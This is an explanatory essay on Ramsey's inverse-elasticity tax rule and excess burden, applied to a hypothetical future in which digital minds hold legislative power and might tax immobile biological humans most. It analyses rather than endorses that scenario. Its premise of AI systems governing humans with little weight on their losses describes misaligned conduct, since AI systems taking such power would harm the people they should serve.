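# Inverse-elasticity taxation and biological humans as an immobile tax base

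## The question and the tax economics it needs

Optimal tax theory is about how a government can raise the revenue it needs while harming taxpayers as little as possible. One of its oldest results comes from a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey. Economists usually teach it in a simplified form, the inverse-elasticity rule, which says that under certain assumptions, tax rates should be higher on things whose quantity changes less in response to tax. The textbook cases are goods such as salt, which people keep buying whatever it costs. The same reasoning applies to people. The IFS, a British institute that studies taxes and public spending, advises in its book on tax design that rates should in general be higher where they change behaviour less, and that if some groups respond to high rates more than others, governments might want to design the tax system accordingly.

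That advice has an awkward application in a possible future society where digital minds write the tax law and want only to raise revenue with the least economic loss. Digital minds run on computer hardware and can move, multiply and change speed. Biological humans move and multiply slowly by comparison, and they cannot choose how fast they think. Would ordinary textbook economics then lead the legislators to tax humans most?

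### The imagined society

The question assumes that digital minds are the majority and hold the power to set taxes. It also assumes that humans own some land and some wealth, though they may earn little from work, and that the state needs revenue for shared services such as courts or power grids. Finally, it assumes that the law is enforced, so officials collect the taxes that the legislature has passed and nobody seizes what humans own.

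A sceptic will doubt the last of these assumptions, since a majority of much faster minds might not bother with tax law. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason to think they would. AIs that own property need a stable system of ownership, and each has reason to fear that once expropriation becomes normal, its own property may be taken next. AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) extends the argument and covers partial expropriation, which is close to taxation. A legislature can legally take a large part of what someone owns, so assuming that the law is enforced rules out theft but doesn't limit the tax rate.

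*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models nearly the reverse of this society. In the late stage of the model, a single AI entity owns all the capital, and a planner sets the tax on behalf of humans, giving no weight to the AI's own satisfaction. In the simplest version, the best tax takes a yearly share of the AI's capital equal to the rate at which humans discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 per cent. The rate is strikingly low for a planner indifferent to the AI's losses, because capital left with the AI keeps growing and can be taxed in later years. The 4 per cent figure does not transfer to humans under digital rule, because the taxed party in the model runs the productive economy, while humans in the imagined society might own a good deal but produce very little.

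### Excess burden and elasticity

A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, land value, wealth or spending. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), a shorter companion article in *The future of tax policy*. If machines did nearly all the work, human wages would be a small tax base, and a legislature that wanted revenue from humans would have to tax mainly their land, savings and spending.

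A tax transfers money from the payer to the state. Most taxes also cause a further loss, because people change what they do to pay less tax and give up things they valued. Hines (2007), in *Excess Burden of Taxation*, defines the excess burden as this additional loss. Economists commonly measure it as the area of a triangle whose base and height are the tax per unit and the change in the quantity traded. For a tax on salt, CORE Econ's *The effect of a tax* gives the loss as half the fall in quantity multiplied by the tax per unit.

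In an invented example, sellers will supply any amount of a good at $10, and buyers take 100 units. The state adds a tax of $2 per unit, so the price rises by 20 per cent, to $12. How far purchases fall depends on the buyers' elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity they buy changes when the price changes by one per cent.

| Units sold after the tax | Elasticity (ignoring the minus sign) | Revenue | Excess burden | Total loss to buyers |
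|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| 90 | 0.5 | $180 | $10 | $190 |
| 60 | 2 | $120 | $40 | $160 |

When buyers drop from 100 units to 60, the triangle's area is half of 40 times $2, or $40. Buyers valued each of those 40 units at more than the $10 it cost to supply, but the units are no longer sold. When buyers cannot cut back, the state collects $200 and no value is lost.

The last column shows the opposite pattern. Buyers who cannot cut back lose the most, $200, even though the tax on them has no excess burden. So a tax can have little or no excess burden and still be very hard on the people who pay it. CORE Econ makes the same observation about salt, which rulers in ancient India, monarchical France, Tsarist Russia and British India all taxed. Low elasticity lets a tax raise a lot of revenue with little waste, but it also puts most of the burden on consumers. French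 resentment of the salt tax helped cause the Revolution.

The excess burden also grows faster than the tax. If demand follows a straight line, doubling the tax in the middle row to $4 cuts sales to 80, raises revenue from $180 to $320, and raises the excess burden from $10 to $40. At $20 nobody buys anything, so revenue is zero and the excess burden is $1,000. Hines points out that excess burdens are modest at low tax rates but can exceed revenue at high ones. So a base that barely shrinks under a light tax may still be a poor target for a very heavy one.

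People can seem unresponsive to a wage tax that still creates excess burden, because two effects may cancel out and leave their working hours unchanged. The tax makes people poorer, which is a reason to work more, and it reduces what they earn per hour, which is a reason to work less. Only the second, the substitution effect, creates excess burden. Careful measures therefore use "compensated" responses, from which economists have removed the effect of being poorer.

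The elasticity of a tax base also depends on how long people have to respond to the tax. In the IFS's example, a higher petrol tax cuts petrol use more in the long run than in the short run, because drivers come to want more efficient cars and manufacturers start to supply them. Korinek and Lockwood similarly warn that capital can look fixed only because nobody has yet had time to build more of it or to stop building it.

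Hines reports estimates that put these losses, known as the excess burden of taxation, at up to 75 per cent of the revenue collected, with considerable uncertainty about the true figure. The estimates are based on how taxable income as a whole responds to tax rates. That response includes avoidance as well as changes in work, and it is strongest among people with high incomes.

The top row of the table is close to a lump-sum tax, which is a tax whose amount the taxpayer can do nothing to change. Such a tax has no excess burden at any rate that people can pay. A government could in principle tie it to a fixed trait such as age, or charge everyone the same. Britain tried an equal charge with its community charge, better known as the poll tax, and the IFS cites the public reaction as a graphic illustration of why such taxes are politically unattractive. Stiglitz explains in *In Praise of Frank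 Ramsey’s Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* that if everyone were identical, an equal charge per head would do, and there would be no need for taxes that distort behaviour. Governments use distorting taxes because they care that an equal charge weighs more on the poor. Digital legislators with no interest in distribution would lack that reason, so they would consider charges per head before a table of elasticities. Where minds can multiply, though, a tax per head might change the number of heads.

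### Who pays a tax and who bears it

The person or business legally required to pay a tax may not be the one who bears the loss. In *Tax Incidence*, Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) call the legal obligation statutory incidence and the actual burden economic incidence. They illustrate the difference with the American payroll tax. Employers and employees each owe half, but on the standard view employees bear all of it because their wages are lower than they would otherwise be.

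In the standard model, the split of a tax between buyers and sellers depends only on their elasticities, and the side that responds less to price bears more of the tax. Suppose a one per cent rise in price makes sellers offer 2 per cent more and buyers take 0.5 per cent less. The buyers' share of a small tax is then 2 divided by 2.5, or 80 per cent, and the sellers bear the remaining 20 per cent. It makes no difference which side is legally required to pay. The IFS gives the example of stamp duty, a tax that the buyer of a house pays in Britain. If the supply of houses is completely fixed, the duty does not change the most that buyers will pay in total, so the price falls by the amount of the duty and the seller bears it. By the same logic, if digital minds paid a duty when they bought land from humans, the humans could bear all of it.

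The evidence for this model is weaker than its place in textbooks suggests. *Tax Incidence Anomalies* (Benzarti 2024) reviews two decades of studies and finds frequent, large departures from it. When France cut its value-added tax on sit-down restaurants, consumers got roughly 13 per cent of the benefit and restaurant owners about 55 per cent, with the rest going to workers and suppliers. Increases in value-added tax fall mostly on consumers, however, and in some of the evidence this difference between cuts and increases persists ten years later. Contrary to the standard view, firms also seem to bear most of the employer's part of payroll taxes, which Benzarti thinks is probably due to norms of fair pay. Nobody knows whether digital minds would have such norms. As in the model, the first question to ask about a tax is still who can escape it, but elasticities alone will not reliably predict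 who ends up poorer.

### Taxing the person and taxing the asset

A residence-based tax applies to everything that people living in a government's territory own or earn, wherever it is. A source-based tax applies to what is located or happens in the territory, whoever owns it. Personal income tax is mostly residence-based, and corporation tax is mostly source-based. Sørensen (2006), in *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive?*, describes residence-based taxes on capital as taxes on saving and source-based ones as taxes on investment.

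Suppose a human lives in country A and owns a house there, a field in country B, and shares in a company whose data centres are in B. A residence-based tax in A applies to her income from all three. She can avoid it by moving to a third country, which for a human means leaving a home, a language and perhaps a family. A source-based tax in B applies to the field and the company's profits, wherever she lives. The company can avoid part of this tax by building its next data centre elsewhere. The field can't be moved, and if she sells it, the new owner owes the tax. A digital mind that owns the field next door pays the same rate.

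Griffith, Hines and Sørensen explain in *International Capital Taxation* that governments tax business profits mainly where they are earned (the source principle), partly because a company taxed on its worldwide income can move its headquarters abroad. Governments also have difficulty finding out what individuals own in other countries. Sørensen notes that taxes on personal wealth may therefore fall mainly on domestic investments, as if they were source-based.

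A source-based tax on capital can also fall on people who cannot leave. Suppose investors can earn 5 per cent anywhere in the world, and one small country introduces a tax that takes one percentage point of the return. Investors pull out until the remaining projects earn 6 per cent before tax, so they still earn 5 per cent after it. Wages and rents fall because the country's workers and landowners have less equipment to work with. Sørensen, building on a theorem from the 1980s, concludes that a small open country does better to tax the immobile factors directly, unless investors earn something extra there that they could not earn elsewhere. On this argument, a small jurisdiction's tax on data centres could end up falling on humans even though it is not levied on them. This holds only if capital can go elsewhere. If one digital legislature governed everywhere, capital could not escape the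 tax by moving, although its owners could still save and invest less.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Any of three claims could lead someone to suspect that digital legislators would tax humans most, and people who share this suspicion may believe different ones.

Perhaps humans do not emigrate, have more children or change how they live because of a tax rate. That would matter most for charges on persons and for residence-based taxes. A human's share portfolio could still be highly mobile, because a broker can move it in an afternoon without the owner relocating.

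The claim may instead be that the assets humans own, most obviously land, respond little to taxation. But land responds just as little when a digital mind owns it, so the claim supports a heavy tax on humans in particular only if they hold an unusually large share of their wealth in such assets, or if the law can treat human owners differently.

The remaining claim concerns the legislators, who might care little about what humans lose. Economists express this with a welfare weight, which is the value that whoever sets the tax places on an extra dollar of income for a given person, relative to a dollar of public revenue. A low weight implies nothing about elasticity, since legislators could care little about a group that avoids taxes easily or a lot about one that can't avoid them at all. In the numerical example above, buyers who could not cut back lost $200 and the state gained $200. Whether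 that counts as a costless tax or a serious harm depends on the weight, which the deadweight-loss triangle does not include.

The claims also need different evidence. Data on migration and work would help show how humans respond to taxes, and data on land and capital markets would help show how their assets respond. Neither would show how much digital legislators care about human losses. Whether textbook economics would lead those legislators to tax humans most depends on which of these claims the argument relies on.

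## How the inverse-elasticity rule is derived

Ramsey took his question from the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou, who asked what rates a government should set if it has to raise a fixed sum by taxing goods at a percentage of their prices. Such taxes distort what people buy, and the aim is to raise the sum with the least loss of utility. Ramsey left distribution out of the problem by assuming that all taxpayers are identical. According to Prosper Australia, a group that campaigns for taxes on land, he also meant his answer to apply only after the state had used other taxes and subsidies to correct for harms such as pollution, so that the remaining taxes served only to raise revenue.

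The excess burden of a tax grows faster than its rate, so many small, carefully chosen distortions can do less damage than one large one. Some economists had favoured a single tax, usually on wages, because it would distort only one choice, a view Stiglitz credits Ramsey with overturning.

Ramsey's general result is that the best set of taxes reduces the quantity of every good by the same proportion. These are compensated reductions, which leave out the effect of people being poorer. He proved the result for cases where the government needs only a little revenue, and for cases where it may need more but utility is quadratic, which makes demand and supply curves straight lines.

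The least harmful taxes reduce purchases of all goods by the same proportion, rather than raising all prices by the same proportion. Hindriks and Myles explain why in the textbook chapter *Commodity Taxation*. People get utility from the quantities they consume, and prices matter only because they change those quantities. If buyers hardly react to the price of salt but react strongly to the price of cinema tickets, the price of salt has to rise much further for purchases of both to fall by, say, 4 per cent.

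Ramsey saw that some goods might even need a subsidy. His example was sugar and damsons, sour plums that people cook with sugar. A tax on sugar might reduce consumption of damsons proportionally more than consumption of sugar, and the state would then have to subsidise damsons so that both fell by the same proportion.

### Minimising the triangles

The inverse-elasticity rule is a special case of this result, and a short calculation with excess-burden triangles is enough to reach it. Suppose sellers supply any amount of a good at a constant cost, so that buyers bear the whole tax. Let B be what buyers spend on the good before the tax, t the tax as a share of the original price, and e the elasticity of demand, ignoring the minus sign. The tax reduces the quantity by the fraction e × t. Half of that reduction multiplied by the tax gives the area of the triangle:

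excess burden = ½ × e × t² × B

Doubling the elasticity doubles the excess burden, and doubling the tax rate quadruples it. If the tax is so small that we can ignore how much it shrinks the base, the revenue is t × B, the rate times the base.

With two goods, the government wants to make

½e₁t₁²B₁ + ½e₂t₂²B₂

as small as possible while still raising the required revenue R:

t₁B₁ + t₂B₂ = R

A slightly higher t₁ adds excess burden at the rate e₁t₁B₁ and revenue at the rate B₁. So one more unit of revenue from the first good costs e₁t₁ in excess burden, and one more unit from the second costs e₂t₂. If these costs differ, the government can collect the same total with less waste by taking a little more from the cheaper source and a little less from the dearer one. It can make no further improvement once the two costs are equal. Writing k for their common value, the best rates are

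t₁ = k/e₁ and t₂ = k/e₂

Under the inverse-elasticity rule, the elasticity e times the tax rate t equals the same constant k for every good, so a good with a quarter of another's elasticity is taxed at four times the rate. The product e × t is also the proportion by which the tax reduces the quantity of a good, so the same condition gives Ramsey's result that all quantities fall by the same proportion. The value of k depends on how much revenue the government needs.

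### Humans and digital minds in the formula

In an invented example, humans buy one good and digital minds buy another. Each group spends 100 before tax. The human base has an elasticity of 0.25 and the digital base an elasticity of 1, and the state needs to raise 20. Under the rule, the human rate is k/0.25, or 4k, and the digital rate is k. Together they raise 400k + 100k, so k must be 0.04.

| | Tax rate | Tax paid | Fall in quantity | Excess burden |
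|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform tax, human base | 10% | 10 | 2.5% | 0.125 |
| Uniform tax, digital base | 10% | 10 | 10% | 0.500 |
| Inverse-elasticity rule, human base | 16% | 16 | 4% | 0.320 |
| Inverse-elasticity rule, digital base | 4% | 4 | 4% | 0.080 |

The rule reduces the total excess burden from 0.625 under the uniform tax to 0.40. This saving of 0.225 is a little over 1 per cent of the revenue, and to achieve it the legislature raises the human tax bill from 10 to 16.

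Humans lose about 6.2 from the change and digital minds gain about 6.4, counting both tax and excess burden. Almost all of the change is therefore a transfer from humans to digital minds, and a legislature that weighted human losses even 5 per cent more than digital gains would reject it.

The saving is larger when the digital base is more responsive. With a digital elasticity of 3 instead of 1, the rule gives rates of about 18.5 per cent for humans and 1.5 per cent for digital minds, and saves about 1.16 compared with the uniform tax. The efficiency case for taxing humans more therefore depends on digital minds being more responsive, as well as on humans having a low elasticity. If digital minds also responded little, a uniform tax would waste little and the legislature would gain little by departing from it.

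### When sellers respond too

The rule Ramsey gave for very small taxes uses both demand and supply elasticities. It sets each good's tax rate in proportion to the sum of the reciprocals of its two elasticities. Prosper Australia quotes this rule and complains that economists credit Ramsey with a result his paper does not contain. *The Ramsey Rule Revisited* points out that the version using only demand elasticities normally holds only when costs are constant. Supply is then infinitely elastic, so the reciprocal of its elasticity is zero.

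Ramsey's formula follows from his equal reductions in a few steps. A tax of t drives a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep. Part of the gap is a rise in the buyers' price, and the rest is a fall in the sellers' price. Suppose the quantity falls by a fraction f. Buyers cut back by f only if their price rises by f divided by the demand elasticity, and sellers cut back by f only if their price falls by f divided by the supply elasticity. The two price changes add up to the tax, so

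t = f × (1/demand elasticity + 1/supply elasticity)

The best taxes make f the same for every good, so the rates are proportional to the sum in brackets.

The elasticity of supply can affect the optimal tax rate more than the elasticity of demand. Suppose buyers give up a good easily, with a demand elasticity of 2, but sellers can hardly cut production, with a supply elasticity of 0.1. The sum of the reciprocals is 0.5 + 10, or 10.5. For the human good in the example, with a demand elasticity of 0.25 and constant costs, the sum is only 4. The first good should therefore be taxed at more than two and a half times the rate of the second, although its buyers are eight times as responsive. Its sellers would also bear about 95 per cent of the tax. If humans owned assets in nearly fixed supply, they could lose heavily as sellers under Ramsey's formula, whatever their elasticities as buyers.

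When either elasticity is zero, its reciprocal is infinite. Ramsey concluded that if the supply of or demand for a good is absolutely inelastic, all the revenue should come from that good. Pigou restated this in his public finance textbook, writing that the tax on every other commodity "must be nil" (quoted in Gaffney 2008, *A.C. Pigou on Supply, Demand, and Taxation*). If the human elasticity in the example were zero, humans would pay all 20 and there would be no excess burden. Prosper Australia applies the remark to land, the usual example of something in fixed supply.

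Ramsey wrote that taxing an absolutely inelastic good "does not diminish utility at all". That can only be true of utility beyond the revenue collected, since whoever pays the 20 is still poorer. He also wrote that if several goods are absolutely inelastic, the revenue should come from them in any proportions the government likes. So if humans and digital minds each owned something that could not respond to tax, the legislature would have no efficiency reason to prefer taxing the humans.

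### How far the rule depends on its assumptions

The calculation treated the two demands as independent, so that the price of one good does not affect purchases of the other. If people instead use the goods together, and a 1 per cent rise in either price also reduces purchases of the other good by 0.1 per cent, equal reductions require rates of about 17.1 per cent and 2.9 per cent. The ratio between the rates rises from four to six. If the goods are substitutes, with a cross-effect of the same size in the opposite direction, the rates are about 15.2 per cent and 4.8 per cent. Ramsey's general result still holds in both cases, but own-price elasticities alone no longer determine the rates.

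Untaxed goods cause a similar complication, and the most important is leisure. In 1953 the economists Corlett and Hague argued that a government that cannot tax leisure should put higher taxes on the things people consume with it. If people used a good only during their leisure and in strict proportion to it, taxing the good would be the same as taxing leisure.

The assumption of small taxes matters less. In the example, both quantities fall by 4 per cent, so rates of 16 and 4 per cent would collect 19.2, not 20. With straight-line demand, the rates that collect exactly 20 are about 16.7 and 4.2 per cent, still in a ratio of four to one. Their excess burden is 0.44, against 0.72 for a uniform tax that raises the same amount. But a heavy tax can change the elasticity itself. On a straight-line demand curve, a good that starts with an elasticity of 0.25 reaches an elasticity of 1 once the tax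 has raised its price by 150 per cent. Revenue peaks at a rate of 200 per cent.

Hindriks and Myles give a version of the rule that does not require small taxes:

tax as a share of the taxed price = [(λ − α)/λ] × 1/e

Here α is the utility a taxpayer gets from one more unit of income, and λ is the utility taxpayers lose when the government raises one more unit of revenue. Because taxes distort choices, λ is larger than α. In the example, λ is about 4 per cent larger, because the last unit of revenue costs taxpayers that unit plus 0.04 units of excess burden.

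A monopolist selling several products follows a formula of the same form, except that its markup, as a share of the price, is 1/e, without the fraction that multiplies it in Ramsey's rule. The French economist Marcel Boiteux reached Ramsey's result independently in 1956, while working out how a regulated utility should price its services to cover its fixed costs. The resemblance between such prices and a monopolist's led some economists to think better of monopoly. Stiglitz objects that a government would also consider how its prices affect other tax revenue and who ends up paying, while a monopolist would consider neither. The resemblance is still a reason to be wary of digital legislators, because higher rates on less responsive taxpayers would be consistent with either trying to spare everyone unnecessary losses or extracting as much as possible.

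### Why identical taxpayers would not need the rule

Ramsey's two remaining assumptions are hard to reconcile. He ruled out lump-sum taxes and assumed that everyone is identical, but if everyone were identical, Stiglitz's equal charge per head would be enough. Ramsey's problem therefore arises in practice only because people differ.

Later writers accepted this. Diamond and Mirrlees, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971), begin with a single-consumer economy and observe that a poll tax would solve its revenue problem completely. They study taxes on goods in that economy only to prepare for the case of many consumers, and say that the simple case "has little intrinsic interest". *On the Switch from Direct to Indirect Taxation* likewise treats differences between individuals as essential to the choice between taxing income and taxing spending.

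If one person bought both goods in the two-base example, Ramsey's argument would work without any further judgement about people. Moving from the uniform tax to rates of 16 and 4 per cent would leave her total bill at 20 and save her 0.225, so she would have every reason to welcome it. In the example, though, humans buy one good and digital minds the other. The arithmetic is the same, but humans pay for a saving that goes to digital minds. Adding the two triangles together treats a loss to a human and an equal loss to a digital mind as interchangeable, and nothing in the derivation supports that.

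Efficiency also does not favour a high human share of the tax if both groups can be charged lump-sum taxes. A tax of 10 on each group would have no excess burden, and neither would a tax of 20 on one group and nothing on the other. This changes if digital minds can avoid a per-head tax by running fewer copies, because the tax would then distort their choices, while the tax on humans might not distort theirs.

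The pattern of rates can reverse when economists bring differences between people back into the model. Stiglitz finds something "distinctly unpleasant" in Ramsey's recommendations because they imply high taxes on necessities, which poor people in particular cannot easily cut back. In 1972 he and Anthony Atkinson showed that a government sufficiently concerned about inequality might tax perfume more than food, even though buyers respond more to the price of perfume. Hindriks and Myles report a calculation from Indian survey data that gives extra weight to poorer households. In the two versions they show, the best policy slightly subsidises cereals and milk products and taxes edible oils at about 35 per cent.

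### Rents come first

Diamond and Mirrlees put Ramsey's problem into a model of the whole economy, in which the prices of goods and labour adjust together. They showed that his results hold at the margin even when the government needs a lot of revenue. Their well-known argument against taxes that disrupt production comes from the same model.

Diamond and Mirrlees found that under the best set of taxes, the extra revenue from slightly raising the tax on a good, divided by the quantity of the good, is the same for every good. The quantity measures the immediate harm to buyers, since a person who buys 50 units loses about $50 when the price of each goes up by a dollar. The last increase in each tax therefore raises the same revenue per dollar of harm. If raising one tax would bring in less revenue per dollar of harm than raising another, the planner should lower the first and raise the second.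 Diamond and Mirrlees thought a planner in an advanced country could reasonably gather the information needed to check whether taxes meet this condition.

Ramsey's formula includes supply elasticities, but the inverse-elasticity version of Diamond and Mirrlees's result does not. Stiglitz attributes this apparent conflict to their assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling all inputs doubles output. Competitive firms then earn no pure profit, and no asset earns a rent from being in fixed supply. Supply is in effect infinitely elastic, so the supply term in Ramsey's formula drops out.

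Stiglitz and Dasgupta (1971), in *Differential taxation, public goods, and economic efficiency*, put rents back. Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep an asset in use, so a tax that falls only on rent does not reduce supply. They concluded that a government should tax rents first and turn to distorting taxes only for whatever revenue it still needs. Where it taxes rents and pure profits at a rate s, and demands are independent, the tax on each good is proportional to

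1/demand elasticity + (1 − s)/supply elasticity

For a good with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.25, the inverse elasticities sum to 2 + 4, or 6, when rents are untaxed. A 50 per cent tax on rents halves the supply term, reducing the sum to 4, and a 100 per cent tax removes that term, leaving 2. The supply term shrinks because a tax on a good in limited supply is partly an indirect tax on its owners' rents. If the state already taxes those rents, a higher tax on the good reduces what the rent tax collects.

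In a society of humans and digital minds, Stiglitz and Dasgupta's argument implies that the legislature should look for rents to tax before it taxes human necessities such as food or housing, however inelastic the demand for those necessities may be. These rents can go to digital firms as well as humans, and a digital firm with a monopoly may earn large ones.

Taxes on rents can raise only limited revenue. Tax officials often cannot separate pure profit from the reward for running a business well, and a 100 per cent tax on both would remove the reason to make an effort. Where a government cannot tax a rent directly, Stiglitz and Dasgupta recommend a higher tax on the product that generates it. For instance, a state that could not tax oil producers' rents might tax petrol more heavily and accept some distortion in production.

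### Adding an income tax

Ramsey assumed a government that could tax only goods. Most governments can also tax income, and Stiglitz and Atkinson, in *The Design of Tax Structure* (1976), asked whether taxing goods at different rates would still be useful. In *Pareto Efficient Taxation and Expenditures* (2017), Stiglitz recalls that they wrote partly to criticize Ramsey taxation, which seemed to justify high taxes on food, and that their result was stronger than they had expected.

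The Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem concerns a government that can choose any schedule of income tax rates and sets it optimally. If people's preferences are "weakly separable" between work and goods, the government should not tax goods at different rates. Weak separability means that the way people divide a given after-tax income among goods does not depend on how many hours they worked to earn it. Differences in the elasticity of demand for salt, cinema tickets or housing are then no reason to tax one more than another.

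Kaplow (2004), in *On the Undesirability of Commodity Taxation*, proved that the result holds even if the income tax is badly designed. His argument starts from any system that taxes goods at different rates and replaces it in stages:

1. The government abolishes the taxes on goods. At each level of income it also adjusts the income tax so that people who work as much as before are exactly as well off as before.
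2. People do work as much as before. With separable preferences, each possible income now gives the same satisfaction from goods as it did under the old system, so the choice between work and leisure has not changed.
3. Nobody can now afford the goods they used to buy. Anyone who could would do better still by choosing a different mix at the new, undistorted prices, and the first step has ruled out any gain.
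4. Since incomes before tax are the same and the old purchases are out of reach, everyone must be paying more tax in total. The government therefore has a surplus, and it can share this out so that everybody gains.

The surplus in Kaplow's proof is the excess burden of the old taxes on goods. Taxing goods at different rates distorts spending without reducing the distortion of work, so removing the differences frees resources.

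Stiglitz writes that he and Atkinson never found separability plausible. Someone with no free time has little use for skis, so how much a person values skis compared with food depends on how much she works. Econometric studies of household spending have also rejected the assumption. The theorem also requires that people's tastes not vary with their ability to earn, according to an explanation on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy website. This condition matters more here, and humans and digital minds would surely fail it. Humans need food, digital minds need computing hardware, and the two groups' earnings might be very far apart. What someone buys would then help reveal which group they belong to, and the theorem would not rule out different tax rates.

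Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet (2001), in *Direct versus indirect taxation*, found another exception: if people differ in both what they already own and how productive they are, and the government can observe neither, taxing goods at different rates remains useful even when preferences are separable. Humans in the imagined society might earn almost nothing and still own very different amounts. Two of them with the same low wage would owe the same tax on earnings, but their spending would show which one was rich. It might therefore make sense to tax the goods that wealthy humans buy at a higher rate, even if demand for them were quite elastic.

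## Whether humans or digital minds respond less to tax

In the two-base example, the rule put the higher rate on humans because their elasticity was 0.25 and that of digital minds was 1, but both numbers were invented. Nobody has observed how digital minds respond to a tax, so we can only guess their elasticity from what they could do to pay less and how quickly they could do it. They could leave, work less, run fewer copies, move or relabel assets, or hide income. Humans can do most of these things too, at different speeds and costs.

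According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, economists turn to labour taxes when revenue runs short because they think labour is less mobile than capital. A digital mind doesn't fit this distinction well, because it performs labour but can move to a new machine like any other software.

### Leaving the jurisdiction

Emigrating to escape a tax is slow and expensive for a human. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a society of uploads, computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. He expected uploads to travel long distances over ordinary communication lines, so one might change country in the time it takes to send a large file.

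He also saw a reason for uploads to stay where they are. Anyone who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and force them to work as slaves, so without strong cryptography uploads might be wary of travelling as data. A digital mind also needs a computer at its destination, which is a small constraint on one mind but limits how many can move together. If the rest of the world has spare hardware for a twentieth of a country's digital minds, no more than a twentieth can leave at once without running more slowly.

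Digital minds may also want to stay near each other. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview with Hanson, describes a few huge, hot cities packed with computer hardware, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Minds that run close together can meet in virtual offices without moving, and a mind that left on its own would lose that advantage.

How long such a city could keep its residents depends on how fast other places can build. Hanson thinks the digital economy might double every month. At that pace, a haven with room for a twentieth of the city's present population would have room for all of it in under five months. He also expects the few places that adopt friendly rules early to dominate the world soon afterwards. Hanson assumes little regulation in these forecasts, partly because he finds that case easier to analyse.

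### Copies and the wage they work for

Hanson's most important argument that the digital tax base is responsive concerns the number of minds. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. She may accept if the copy could repay a loan for its hardware and still have enough for a life worth living. Uploads who reason like this keep copying themselves until the wage falls to the lowest they will accept. Even a few of them can fill the whole profession with their copies, so wages for contract lawyers fall to near the lowest that any one capable upload will accept.

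In the io9 interview, Hanson breaks that wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to keep two productive minds competing for the job. The training share is small if many copies use the same training.

Suppose an hour of a digital lawyer's work costs $1.00 in hardware and power. Training adds 15 cents and the extra payoff 5 cents, so the wage is $1.20. The legislature then taxes this work at 15 cents an hour. Lawyers already trained may go on working for $1.05 after tax, since that still covers their running costs. But nobody will pay to train new ones until the wage reaches $1.35, a rise of 12.5 per cent. If buyers' elasticity of demand is 2, they then buy about a quarter fewer hours. In the long run the tax reduces the number of copies, and buyers bear all of it. Some buyers would be human, and if they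 bought a tenth of the lawyers' time, they would pay about a tenth of the tax, even though the law placed it on digital minds.

Hanson thought that politicians who had to act on uploads would do better to tax uploads and their copies than to ban them, and to give the money to whoever would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than in a world without uploads. In a footnote he adds that, if one counts each copy separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Digital legislators who counted that way would have a reason unrelated to elasticity to tax humans instead.

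Digital minds could avoid a charge per head even more easily than a charge per hour. Hanson expects a mind that runs twice as fast to need hardware that costs twice as much. The hardware that runs a thousand minds at human speed could therefore run one mind a thousand times faster, which would cut the total charge by 99.9 per cent while keeping all the hardware in use. The switch would rarely be so complete, because many jobs require a mind to match the speed of the people or machines it works with. Hanson also expects most workers to be copies that run for an eight-hour shift and then end, because a copy that also rested for 16 hours would need three times as much hardware per hour of work. The number of taxable persons could therefore change greatly between morning and evening, so the law would have to specify when to count them.

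The human population responds to tax far more slowly than the population of digital minds. A charge on each human might lead to fewer births, but it would take decades to change the adult population much. Economists since Malthus have asked whether population grows until wages fall to subsistence. An Econlib discussion of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* calls that model a colossal failure for biological humans, but accepts that it would suit minds that people can copy like software. Humans might have one quick way to escape a tax on being human, which is to become uploads, and Hanson suggests that digital charity might offer them that option. If uploading were cheap and people trusted it, the human population could shrink within a few years of a heavy tax on humans.

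### Reasons to expect little response from digital minds

Leisure is the main reason economists expect a wage tax to distort work. Hanson mentions a simple economic model that explains why people take more leisure where income taxes are high. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) suggest in *How to Count AIs* that taxes may distort AIs' behaviour less than humans', because AIs may have no clear sense of leisure. A mind that has nothing else it wants to do with its time will work whether it keeps 90 per cent of its pay or 50 per cent.

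Hanson's account of competition supports this. He expects evolution to favour uploads that maximise the long-term return on everything they do, including their leisure. Minds that rest for pleasure would make up less and less of the population, and the response that economists usually measure when they study taxes on work would shrink with them.

However, a digital worker that never wants a day off may still stop running. In the example, an hour of work costs $1.00 in hardware and power. A tax that leaves the lawyer with $1.05 doesn't change how much it works now, but one that leaves $0.95 shuts it down. The owner of the hardware can also use it for something else. So the argument from leisure and Hanson's argument about copies can both be true, because the first is about how long an existing mind works and the second is about how many minds exist. Which matters more depends on how far digital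 wages exceed the cost of running and training a worker. Under free copying the gap is small, and even a light tax reduces the number of digital workers.

The gap could also be large. Suppose the law limits the number of digital lawyers, and scarcity pushes their wage to $2.00. A tax of 50 cents leaves $1.50, which still covers the full cost of $1.20, so every permitted copy keeps working. The 80 cents above cost is economic rent, and the state can tax it without reducing the amount of work done. A group of copies might create the same rent without a legal limit. Hanson notes that a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make to control its prices, though part of the extra income would have to repay a large initial investment in training.

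The strongest evidence that digital minds are tied to a place is that they need heavy, expensive equipment, including chip factories, power plants and data centres. A mind cannot run without hardware, and Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen copy of an AI that has no computing power to DNA in a test tube. They think governments could use access to computing power and large markets as chokepoints against AI-run companies that flee to lax jurisdictions. A state that taxed the hardware would not need to know how many minds were running on it, or how fast.

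*A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026) argues that computing infrastructure, unlike land and most labour, can relocate, so a compute tax in the United States alone would push AI training to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever electricity is cheap. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) likewise argues that AI capital is too small and too elastic a tax base to raise much revenue. In an economy run by digital minds, however, computing hardware might be the largest tax base of all. The concern about elasticity would still apply, but mainly to new data centres, because an owner will keep an existing one open as long as its after-tax income covers its running costs.

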